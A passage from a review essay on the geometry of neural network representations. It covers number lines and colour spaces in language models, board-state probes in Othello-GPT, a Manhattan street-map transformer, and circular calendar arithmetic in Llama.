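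Results for individual neurons are also mixed. Monkeys have neurons that respond most strongly to one number, with a bell-shaped decline on either side. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for similar neurons in 17 language models, and the kind they found depended on how they searched. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily. When they allowed curved responses, they found neurons with bell-shaped responses in every model. In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, many of these responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", so they were not simply detecting digits.

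### The same relations in different directions

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, tested whether language models keep the same arrangement of number vectors across tasks. They put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, sequence, and properties such as being odd or prime. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation for one task usually accounted for less than 20 percent of the variance in another. Even so, when they shifted, rotated and resized one task's arrangement to fit another's, the remaining mismatch averaged only 0.010 across the models. When they shuffled the numbers, it was 0.077 to 0.273.

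That is better evidence of shared distances than the correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 that Hu and colleagues also report, because correlations can be high even when some distances are stretched more than others. In the sentences about odd and even numbers, the direction that separated odd from even was almost perpendicular (89 degrees) to the direction for size. A model can therefore move 3 away from 4 and towards 5 to separate odd from even without disturbing the number line it uses for size.

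Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found the same pattern with causal interventions. They gave Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, addition and subtraction problems as text or as images. For each combination of operation and format, they found 22 directions that controlled the answer. Swapping a vector's coordinates along these directions could change the answer from 52 to 71, for example. Using the text directions on images of the same operation, or the reverse, recovered 53 percent of the effect on average. Adding a rotation and one overall change of scale raised this to 91 percent, and a map that could stretch different directions by different amounts raised it only to 96 percent. A scaled isometry therefore approximately maps the changes from one number to another in text onto those in images, which are about two thirds as large.

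Juan and colleagues tested whether the match reflected only the digit that the model was about to write. Of the 22 directions, they isolated the 13 that the output layer does not use to choose the next digit. These still encoded the number, and changing them often altered the second digit of the answer without changing the first.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that distances among number vectors match more closely across model families than distances among vectors for random pieces of words. But agreement between tasks, formats or models can't show which metric they share, because two evenly spaced number lines would match each other as well as two logarithmic ones would.

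### Wavelengths, perceived colours and colour names

A physicist might measure the distance between two colours by the difference in wavelength. This puts the colours of the rainbow on a line, with red and violet at opposite ends. But people see red and violet as fairly similar, and purples, which have no single wavelength, connect the two, so perceived hue forms a loop. CIELAB, an international standard, describes each colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Its designers chose the coordinates so that pairs of colours separated by the same straight-line distance would look about equally different. A third metric is based on colour names, and it puts navy and sky blue close together because both are called blue, although navy is much darker.

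Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared language models' representations of colour terms with CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. The models had learned only from text, yet the two arrangements partly matched, and larger models matched better. Text evidently contains much information about how colours look to people. This fits poorly with a simple version of the view that networks recover the physical world, because the matching structure depends on human vision as well as on light.

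Researchers have also compared models with people's similarity judgements. They usually use labels to specify which item in the model corresponds to red in the human data. In *unsupervised alignment*, they withhold the labels and search for the pairing under which the two tables of distances agree best. If red is paired with red and green with green, the distances alone are enough to identify the colours. This test is harder because every rotation of a perfectly even colour circle would fit equally well, so only the irregularities of human colour space could single out the right one.

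Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, also used labels, but measured the match at every layer of four open models. They gave the models short prompts naming a colour, a musical tone, a taste or an emotion, and calculated the distances between the vectors at the end of the prompts. They compared these distances with human similarity data for colour, pitch and taste, and with people's ratings of how pleasant, intense and controlling each word is for emotion. They scored the match by RSA, and also by rotating a flat map of the model's distances to fit a map of the human ones.

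| Domain | Shape at the best layer | Change across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Circle | Peaks in early-middle layers, then weakens; partly recovers in Qwen before falling again |
| Pitch | Smooth arc | Peaks in intermediate layers, then distorts |
| Taste | Map with roughly the human layout | Appears early, then weakens quickly and unevenly |
| Emotion | Layout by pleasantness and intensity | Peaks, then stays comparatively stable |

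Taste gave the weakest result. Its flat map fitted the human map well, but its RSA scores were lower and varied more from layer to layer. The two measures can disagree because a flat map can capture the broad layout of a few tastes while missing much of the variation in the distances between them. The results therefore give some support for the rough arrangement of tastes but little for the finer distances.

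The prompts may have supplied some of the geometry. Singh and Chopra described each colour by a code such as #9B081A, which gives its amounts of red, green and blue. A model that could read those amounts could arrange the hues in a circle without having learned how colours look. They described tones by frequency in hertz, so the arc for pitch might be the compressed number line. Some taste stimuli were mixtures with names like "Quinine-Sugar", which overlap with the names of their ingredients. Useful controls would be prompts that use note names or colour words such as "crimson", and tests on an untrained copy of each model.

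### Why geometry fades in later layers

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also reports that the match with CIELAB peaks and then collapses in deeper layers. It attributes the collapse to the demands of predicting words, where perceptual similarity is useful as an intermediate step but is not the goal. This explanation is plausible for Singh and Chopra's prompts too. After "The description of color given as #9B081A", the next word could well be "is" whatever the colour, so keeping red near orange, or even apart from green, would do little to help the last layer predict it.

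Wording affects how well a model preserves the distances between colours. In the multilingual models, descriptions that contained a basic colour term such as "red" matched perception better than those that did not, both at the peak and in the final layer. Figurative descriptions matched less well. Colours from the Munsell system, a standard collection of colour samples, also matched better, and the match lasted through more layers. This suggests that models link text to perceived colour largely through common colour names.

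In the first layer of Llama-2 7B, Zhu and colleagues' probes gave similar predictions for all numbers of the same length, as if the layer encoded only the number of digits. By layer 10 the predictions followed the numbers closely, and in later layers they became noisier. Yet the logarithmic pattern that Cacioli measured at the number itself was strongest in the second half of Llama 3's layers. Pushing the activations along the magnitude direction at layer 5 affected comparisons about four times as much as pushing them in a random direction, but at layer 23 it had hardly more effect than a random push. A layer with a striking number line may therefore contribute little to comparing numbers.

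### What would explain the compression

The view that geometry copies text gives the most natural explanation of the number line, because small numbers are much more common than large ones. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that frequency falls roughly as 1/n^0.77. According to the theory of *efficient coding*, a system with limited precision should devote more of it to common values. In the simplest version, a number's position is the share of all mentions that go to numbers no larger than it. If frequency fell exactly as 1/n, this rule would give a logarithmic scale. With an exponent of 0.77, each power of ten should take up about 1.7 times as much room as the one before. The scaling indices that AlQuabeh and colleagues found with PCA were all lower, so the models compress numbers more than the rule predicts.

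The frequency of numbers could also produce the pattern without any representation of size. If frequency falls as a power of n, its logarithm is a linear function of log n, so a network that arranged numbers by log frequency would seem to have a logarithmic number line. Cacioli tested this with 26 nouns whose frequencies matched those of the numbers. Distances among the nouns followed their meanings and hardly followed their frequencies, which counts against the frequency explanation.

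The other possible explanation is that human perception shapes how people write about numbers. "About 500" covers a wider range than "about 5", and writers use 500 and 510 in more similar ways than 5 and 15. A model could learn ratio-based distances from these habits even if every number were equally common. Both explanations fit the copying view, but they involve different statistics. The recovery view would need the further assumption that a useful model of the world needs ratios more often than plain differences.

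Similarity between digit strings fits the objective view, since the model must predict telephone numbers and codes as well as quantities. The fading of colour in later layers also fits it. Separate directions for different tasks fit the computation view better, although that view doesn't by itself explain why the distances stay the same. The spacing differs between PCA and a fitted projection, which supports the sceptics.

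To separate the effect of frequency from that of human habits of judgement, researchers would need to train models on altered text. Fu and colleagues have already made one suitable version, in which they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number usually appears, regardless of context. Researchers would only need to measure the distances between numbers in models trained on it. For a second version, they could choose passages so that every number from 1 to 999 appeared equally often, leaving the surrounding words unchanged.

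If frequency causes the compression, the compression should survive in the first version and largely disappear in the second. If people's ratio-based use of numbers causes it, the reverse should happen. Round numbers would provide a further check. Since 500 is more common than 480, a line ordered only by frequency would put 500 before 480, among the smaller numbers.

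## Board games and street maps

Board games and street maps allow a stricter test than numbers or colours, because researchers know the rules behind every training sequence and can calculate the true position after every move. But if a probe can read the contents of each square, or the current street corner, from the network's activations, it is easy to mistake this for evidence that the network places similar positions near each other. If the network represented the street corners as perpendicular vectors of equal length, a probe could identify every corner, yet all the corners would be equally far apart.

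### Three distances between positions

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Black moves first and can choose from four squares: C5, D6, E3 and F4. The positions after these moves are similar or different depending on the metric:

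| Positions compared | Squares that differ | Moves apart | White's legal replies in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| After E3 and after F4 | 2 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| After E3 and after C5 | 4 | 2 | 0 of 3 |

Othello moves can't be reversed, so counting the moves between positions with different opening moves means going back to the starting position and forward again. White can reply at D3, F3 or F5 after either E3 or F4, but only at C4, C6 or E6 after C5.

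Someone checking a copied diagram would count squares, and a player planning ahead would count moves. The last metric is the most directly useful to a network that only has to predict the next legal move.

### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move is one of 60 tokens, and the input doesn't indicate which squares are adjacent or even that there is a board. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorisation doesn't explain this, since a network trained without any games that open with C5 had an error rate of 0.02 percent.

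Linear probes seemed unable to recover the state of the board. Their error rate in classifying each square as black, white or empty was at least 20 percent, not much better than the rate of about 27 percent for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 percent, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier probes had been trained on the wrong labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" were up to 99.6 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for "black", "white" or "empty". Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about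 to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t is 1, and a linear probe can't recover this from m and t because a weighted sum of them can't give their product.

The choice of labels also changes the distances. Suppose there are 40 discs on the board and a move traps three. With black and white labels, four squares change: the three with trapped discs and the one with the new disc. With mine and theirs labels, 38 squares change, because the turn passes to the other player and the 37 discs that kept their colour swap labels, while the new disc fills an empty square. If distances in the network followed the mine and theirs labels, a position would be far from the next one and much closer to the one after that.

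Interventions show that the network uses its representation of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until the board decoded by their probe differed by one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The average was 0.06 for altered boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a "mine" or "theirs" direction at every layer.

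*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. After the researchers removed the directions that a probe used, the accuracy of a newly trained probe fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, about what guessing among three options would give. The test therefore found no second copy that a linear probe could detect.

### Rules of thumb

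The network may work out some legal moves without using the whole board, even when probes can read the board from its activations. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which probes could read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest at which the network had the right set of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the board filled up. By then a large share of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may rely on local clues, such as whether an empty square has the player's own discs around it. Changing the represented board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, so the network seems to use both the board and local clues.

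A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others went further and described Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many rules that each apply in some situations. Such rules could together produce an accurate board, so the two descriptions are compatible. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. One layer has little capacity to replay a long game capture by capture, so a good approximation of the board may need only shortcuts.

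Chess models resemble Othello-GPT in this respect. In 2024, Adam Karvonen studied a language model trained on chess transcripts. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports his finding that linear probes worked only when they distinguished the player's own pieces from the opponent's. That paper's own probe had an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 means no missed pieces and no false ones. The score was still 0.98 without the empty squares and the pieces in their starting positions, so the probe did more than repeat the opening layout. These scores show that the board's contents can be read from the model, but they don't show which chess positions lie close together in its representations.

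### Distances between squares

An ordinary linear probe treats the board's 64 squares as unrelated, but when Li, Hopkins and colleagues plotted their probes' directions, they saw a rough grid with neighbouring squares near each other. However, probes on an untrained network gave a jumbled version of the same grid, so the plot alone was weak evidence.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, measured the pattern with a more constrained probe. It gives each square a vector r of 52 numbers and each state (mine, theirs or empty) a vector f of two numbers. It converts the activation vector into a 52-by-2 table B, and the score for a square being in a given state is

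rᵀBf.

This probe has a little over half as many adjustable numbers as an ordinary probe, which uses 192 separate directions, but it is still about 99 percent accurate. About 60 percent of the nearest neighbours of each square's vector belong to squares that touch that square on the board. The row and column gaps between two squares account for 54 percent of the variance in how similar their vectors are.

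Some of this comes from the games, since neighbouring squares often have related contents. To measure that share, Lee and colleagues encoded the same boards with a random vector for each combination of square and state, and fitted the probe to those artificial activations. The gaps then accounted for 24 percent of the variance, compared with 3 percent for boards with randomly coloured squares. Othello-GPT therefore learned more of the board's layout in training than the probe would pick up from the statistics of positions alone.

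Vectors are most similar for nearby squares on the same row, column or diagonal, the lines along which discs trap one another. The similarities reflect both how far apart squares are and how they interact under the rules, so they don't exactly match distances on the board.

Lee and colleagues measured distances between squares rather than whole positions, but similarity between the squares' vectors would also affect distances between positions. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of contributions from all the squares, and two neighbouring squares have vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5. If both discs change from mine to theirs, the activation vector moves √3 (about 1.73) times as far as it would for one change. If one disc changes from mine to theirs and the other from theirs to mine, it moves only as far as it would for one change. Both altered boards differ from the original in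 two squares, so a count of differing squares would wrongly rank them as equally far from it.

### Positions with the same legal moves

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to test which Othello positions a trained network treats as similar. They gave positions random labels of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its labels for other positions. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network consistently gives two positions the same label, it treats them as similar.

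The transformer was worse at telling two boards apart when they had the same legal moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Four other kinds of network showed the same gap. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the right legal moves.

The conflict with ordinary distance is clear in a simpler test, in which a walker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. Position 2 is one step from both 1 and 3, but it has the same legal moves as 3 and 4, whereas a walker at 1 can't go left. The networks again separated positions with the same legal moves less well, although the gap was smaller (0.63 against 0.71 for the transformer).

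These tests measure how a network generalises, not the distances between its activation vectors. The Othello positions also came from only 210 openings, all reorderings of the same ten moves. Training on Othello did give the transformer useful information about the board. After fine-tuning, it correctly identified which colour had more discs 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a network without that training. The preference for legal moves affects which boards the network confuses, but it doesn't imply that the network lacks information about the rest of the board.

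### Manhattan from the outside

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested transformers on a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence names an origin and a destination, then lists the moves between them as compass directions, such as N, NE or W. The researchers tried three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks.

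| Training routes | Next move is legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models get excellent results on the first two scores, which earlier researchers had also used, but a legal next move is weak evidence that a model knows the position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

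They therefore compared longer continuations. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different states and checks whether the model identifies continuations that are legal from only one of them. Even the random-walk model failed the compression test about half the time.

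They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because routes from the true map with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate drawing. When the researchers forced detours by replacing three quarters of the model's moves with the legal moves it gave the lowest probability, only 51 percent of its routes were valid. They concluded that the models had not recovered the street map.

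In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues argue against judging such questions by outputs. A lookup table of move sequences could predict noughts and crosses perfectly without containing any model of the board. Conversely, a network with a good map might predict badly because it fails to track its position on the map.

### Manhattan from the inside

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found evidence of that opposite error in the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activation vectors over rides passing through it and subtracted the average for all intersections. At layer 18, matching new activation vectors to these averages identified 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy.

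The model also represents the streets. Linear probes for each move predicted which intersection that move would lead to, and were right 89 percent of the time for starting intersections not used to fit the probes.

To test whether the model uses its position, Beckmann and colleagues chose two intersections, each one move from the destination but in different directions. With the taxi at one of them, they subtracted that intersection's vector and added the other's. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would have been correct from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8 percent of the time when they used vectors for random intersections.

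A separate circular representation gives the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal moves but reached distant destinations only 23 percent of the time, down from 94 percent.

A linear probe could also read latitude and longitude from the intersection vectors. At layer 6, its R² was 0.988 for both on intersections not used to fit it. This is higher than the R² for Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world, but an untrained copy of the network already gave 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. Much of this baseline probably arises because rides through neighbouring intersections tend to have nearby origins and destinations, so even random vectors for the origin and destination tokens would give neighbouring intersections similar averages. Beckmann and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the coordinates, so the evidence that it uses a map comes from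 the results on intersections, streets and the direction of the destination.

### How a good map produces bad routes

The model has 4,516 intersection vectors in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and 244 dimensions contain 90 percent of their variance. The vectors must therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. Each intersection's vector is on average 48.1 degrees from the nearest other vector. The cosine of that angle is 0.67, so a signal for one intersection also activates the one with the nearest vector at about two thirds of its strength.

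The right intersection thus leads by only a third of the signal. Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals to a strength of 509, which would give a lead of about 169. In one common type of failure, the median signal was 244, which leaves a lead of about 81. Unrelated activity had a typical strength of 56 even in slips that did no harm, so a wrong intersection can win without an extreme fluctuation. The model may then choose a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position.

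The tests that produced the strange map made such failures much more likely. Training rides typically began nine moves from the destination, but test rides began 32 moves away. In the tests, 57 percent of the illegal moves came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, a situation that made up 0.1 percent of states on training-like rides.

The compression test seems to have measured the same problem. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 pairs that failed, both activation vectors indicated the correct shared intersection. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The model's errors came after the intersection, on the way to the destination.

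Adding the correct intersection's vector after every move raised the share of test rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This is strong evidence that interference causes many of the failures, though a score of 0.69 leaves much unexplained. The model does navigate unreliably, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues said, but they were wrong to infer that its map was incoherent.

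This defence applies only to the random-walk model. In the two models trained on shortest paths, the averages reliably identified just 13 and 17 percent of intersections, and the street probes were right 24 and 12 percent of the time. The original conclusion looks much sounder for those models.

### Which intersections lie close together

Nearby intersections have slightly similar vectors, but sharing the same legal moves makes vectors more similar than being close together does. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups, each containing intersections with identical legal moves, and averaged the vectors in each group. For 91 percent of intersections, the closest average was that of their own group, even though members of a group can be at opposite ends of Manhattan.

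That figure overstates the grouping, because each average includes the intersection being tested. In a group of 43, the mean size here, even perpendicular vectors would have a cosine of 0.15 with their own group's average. Unrelated vectors spread evenly over all 1,600 dimensions would rarely have a cosine that high with another group's average, so they would usually pass the test too. Passing by chance is harder for the model's vectors, which occupy far fewer dimensions. Shuffling the group labels would measure how often it happens.

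Comparing single intersections avoids the problem. The intersection with the closest vector has the same legal moves 61 percent of the time. Chance would give at most about 10 percent, the share of intersections with the most common set of legal moves. Automatic clustering of the vectors also matched legal moves much better than location, scoring 0.57 against 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

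To isolate the effect of location, Beckmann and colleagues compared pairs with the same legal moves. The average cosine was 0.29 for the geographically closest fifth of pairs and 0.21 for the farthest fifth. The model meets the first grade of claim for the map, a readable coordinate, almost perfectly, but straight-line distances between its representations only weakly indicate distances in the city. The coordinate result comes from layer 6 and the grouping result from layer 18. The two results don't conflict, because a probe for two coordinates ignores most of what determines the distance between representations.

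### Why legal moves come first

The grouping appears early in training, before most individual intersections can be identified. In a smaller random-walk model, Beckmann and colleagues could read the exact set of legal moves for 98 percent of intersections after 3,000 training steps, when only 22 percent of intersections were reliably identifiable. By the end of training, at 300,000 steps, 99.6 percent were identifiable. The share of intersections closest to their own group's average had peaked at 98 percent and fallen to 89 percent by then.

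This order fits the view that the training objective determines which distances the representation keeps. Two intersections with the same legal moves need similar predictions for the next move, so merging them adds little to the loss at first. The network has to separate them to predict later moves, as the transformers trained on grid walks did, but it doesn't have to put them far apart.

Like the taxi model, Llama learned Park and colleagues' word grids from random walks, but each of its tokens named a place, and the representations of neighbouring places ended up close together. The taxi model's tokens named directions, and intersections with the same available directions ended up close together. In both cases, the distances between representations reflected what the model had to output. The comparison is uncontrolled, since Llama learned its grid within a prompt and the taxi model learned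 Manhattan during training. A cleaner test would train two taxi models on the same walks, one to predict directions and the other to predict the names of the next intersections.

Changing the objective in another way has had a modest effect. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes models that also learn to predict their own next internal state, and reports a compression score of 0.71. Beckmann and colleagues measured 0.56 for one of these models and 0.52 for a model of the same size trained only on the next token. The difference was clearer for the streets, where probes were right 95 percent of the time for the first model and 82 percent for the second. The share of intersections closest to their own group's average was slightly lower in the first model, at 85 percent compared with 88.

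There is also some support for the view that computation shapes the geometry. If the model mistakes one intersection for another with the same legal moves, its next move is still legal, and the record of recent positions can then correct the mistake. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that training keeps intersections with the same legal moves grouped together because of this protection. Vafa, Chang and colleagues treat the same bias toward legal moves as a sign that a network has failed to learn the underlying world. In the Manhattan model, the bias coexists with an accurate map, so it isn't by itself evidence that the map is missing.

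The simplest version of the copying view explains the results less well, because it predicts that places visited one after another have the most similar vectors. The kind of text still matters, since the models trained on shortest paths represented the same city much less clearly than the model trained on random walks. But the random-walk set contained about 30 times as many sequences as the shortest-path set, and its model was larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of route type.

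The result is mixed for the view that networks recover the structure of the world. From lists of compass directions, the random-walk model recovered the intersections, most of the streets and a nearly perfect set of coordinates, but its representations did not keep the city's distances. Better training might change that, though so far the trend within a single run gives little reason to expect it. As the grouping by legal moves loosened, the representations of the intersections moved apart, but the measurements do not indicate that they moved into the shape of Manhattan.

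## Whether models compute with the geometry they contain

Beckmann and colleagues could read coordinates from the taxi model's activations, but they didn't test whether the model used them. Finding a map in a network's activations is no evidence by itself that the output depends on it.

### Why a shape may do nothing

A layer responds to an activation vector only through weighted sums of its numbers. Suppose a vector has three numbers, the first two place the days of the week on a circle, and every later weighted sum gives those two a weight of zero. PCA would show the circle and a probe would detect it, but changing those two numbers would not change the output. In a real model, a circle might have formed because the names of neighbouring days appear in similar contexts, or because the model uses it for some other kind of sentence.

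In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekdays and months arranged in circles in the activations of GPT-2 small. But the model correctly completed only 8 of 49 prompts like "Two days from Monday is", and 10 of 144 similar prompts about months. Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. The circles may help the model with ordinary text, but they don't enable it to do this arithmetic.

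To show that a model uses a shape, a researcher has to change only the shape and see the output change as predicted. Replacing the whole vector gives an upper bound for the effect, and changing random directions gives a lower bound. Even a large effect, such as the one from adding noise to representations of dates in Tiblias and colleagues' experiment, may show only that the model uses the information in the shape. To show that the arrangement of the points matters, the researcher needs a prediction that would fail if the points were scrambled, such as a prediction of what the model does at a point halfway between the representations of two days.

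### Circles found without a calendar

Engels and colleagues searched for shapes among the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders. A single direction can't describe a circle, so an autoencoder tends to cover the circle with many similar directions. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting points. They sorted GPT-2's directions into 1,000 groups, inspected about half of them, and found groups for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B they inspected about 2,000 groups and again found the weekdays and months, but no other clear case.

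The search used no calendar information, which partly answers the complaint that researchers find whatever shape they fit. Engels and colleagues chose the circles by eye, so they also scored every group with a formula. A high score meant that a two-dimensional projection of the group did not split into two independent coordinates, or into two features that are never active together. The weekdays ranked 9th of the 1,000 groups, the years 15th and the months 28th. In Mistral, the word "winter" fell between December and January, where a calendar would put it.

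### Editing the starting day

Engels and colleagues then edited the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which can do the task. Llama answered 143 of the 144 month questions correctly and Mistral 125, but each got only about 30 of the 49 weekday questions right. At the token that names the starting day, they fitted two weighted sums that give the day's position on the circle. They set these sums to the values for another day and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions, so that the other directions carried no information about the original day.

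In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did, so two numbers are enough to specify the starting day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

The researchers also moved the vector to points all over the plane, including the centre of the circle and places far outside it. In layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The test covered many positions that no real weekday occupies, but its result has two possible explanations. Later layers might rotate the angle by the number of days, as small networks trained on modular addition do, or they might match each point to the nearest weekday and work from its name. Both would divide the plane into seven wedges.

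Engels and colleagues saw a hint of rotation at the last token. In layer 25 of Mistral, they subtracted from the activations what the starting day and the number of days could each explain alone. The remainder formed a clear circle in the order of the answers, and they suggested that the model might calculate the answer by trigonometry. But a circle of answers could appear in a late layer no matter how the model had computed them.

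### Six plus eight is February

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the calculation itself in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model ordinary addition problems and questions about months, weekdays and hours, with steps of up to two full cycles. For each task, they looked for a few directions that encode one part of the calculation, and tested them by swapping their values between prompts. For example, taking the starting month from "six months after October" and putting it into "two months after April" should produce December.

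The swaps showed that the calculation happens at the last token, in the MLP of layer 18, which is the part of the layer that processes each token separately, using thousands of neurons. Swapping the starting point or the number of steps just before this MLP worked 93 to 99 percent of the time in the three calendar tasks. These swaps worked much less often just after it, where it became possible to swap the answer instead. The answer to ordinary sums appeared at the same place.

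Feucht and colleagues then swapped states between tasks. When they put the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February, the 14th month counting from January. Such swaps gave the predicted month about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly without a swap. In the other direction, putting the state for "six months after August" into a sum made Llama write 14. These swaps gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60 percent of cases, and never gave the name of a month.

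These swaps can distinguish rotation from ordinary addition. On a circle of 12 months, totals of 3 and 15 are the same point, March, but inside a sum they produced different numbers, so Llama had not yet wrapped the total around the year. The swaps also revealed the correct total for 63 percent of the month questions that Llama got wrong. For "twenty months after October", for example, Llama correctly reached 30 but then failed to convert it into June.

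Llama's errors also fit this account, but they are weaker evidence. Llama was always right when the total stayed within the year, but only 55 percent of the time when it passed December. If it used rotation, starting from November would be no harder than starting from January. However, questions that pass December also tend to involve more steps. Engels and colleagues also recorded a near-perfect score for Llama 3 8B on a test that included many questions that passed December, though they used different wording and counted only month names as answers.

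### Twenty-eight neurons

About 0.2 percent of the neurons in layer 18's MLP do most of this computation. Feucht and colleagues picked out 28 neurons whose outputs point mainly along the directions that represent the total in ordinary sums. They switched off these neurons in one test and all the other neurons in that MLP in another.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 active | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
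|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1–7 days ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, 1–12 months ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, 1–24 hours ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the total, repeating every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. These repeating patterns are the same kind of Fourier features as in the number helix. Neurons with the same period together move the vector towards the right place on one circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22, and the groups with periods 5, 10 and 20 all point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by each period. The two neurons with period 2 separate odd totals from even ones, and switching off just those two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

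Llama therefore computes with circles, but not with the calendar's 12-month circle. If the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 each have a radius of 1, totals of 4 and 14 coincide on all three, although they mean April and February. Totals of 2 and 14 both mean February, but they are 2.24 apart. Circles with longer periods separate 4 from 14, but the arrangement still doesn't bring together totals that mean the same month.

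Feucht and colleagues could steer the answer by setting the number circles directly only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size, and even then it failed for some questions. The interpretability company Goodfire acknowledges in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the account is incomplete for this reason. For weekdays, the swaps worked best if Monday counted as 5, but the steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing the results, so the weekday swaps are weaker evidence than the month swaps, although the effect of switching off the neurons doesn't depend on any numbering.

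### Where the circle disappears and returns

Llama's calendar circle is present at the token for the starting month in every layer. At the last token, where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25. Their probes searched only the five components with the most variation, and Engels and colleagues had to remove other information before the answer's circle became visible in Mistral. The probes might therefore have missed a faint circle at layer 18. The swaps that kept 3 and 15 apart are better evidence, because they don't depend on whether a probe finds a shape.

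Wurgaft and colleagues studied the same model at the same token, but at layer 28 of 32, after the circle has returned. They fitted one curve to the activations and another to the output probabilities. To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = √[½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²],

which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities that don't overlap. If Llama always gave one day all the probability, any two days would be exactly 1 apart and the outputs would have no order. The loop in the outputs thus comes from the small probabilities that Llama gives to days near the right one.

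The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlate with distance along the curve or surface of outputs.

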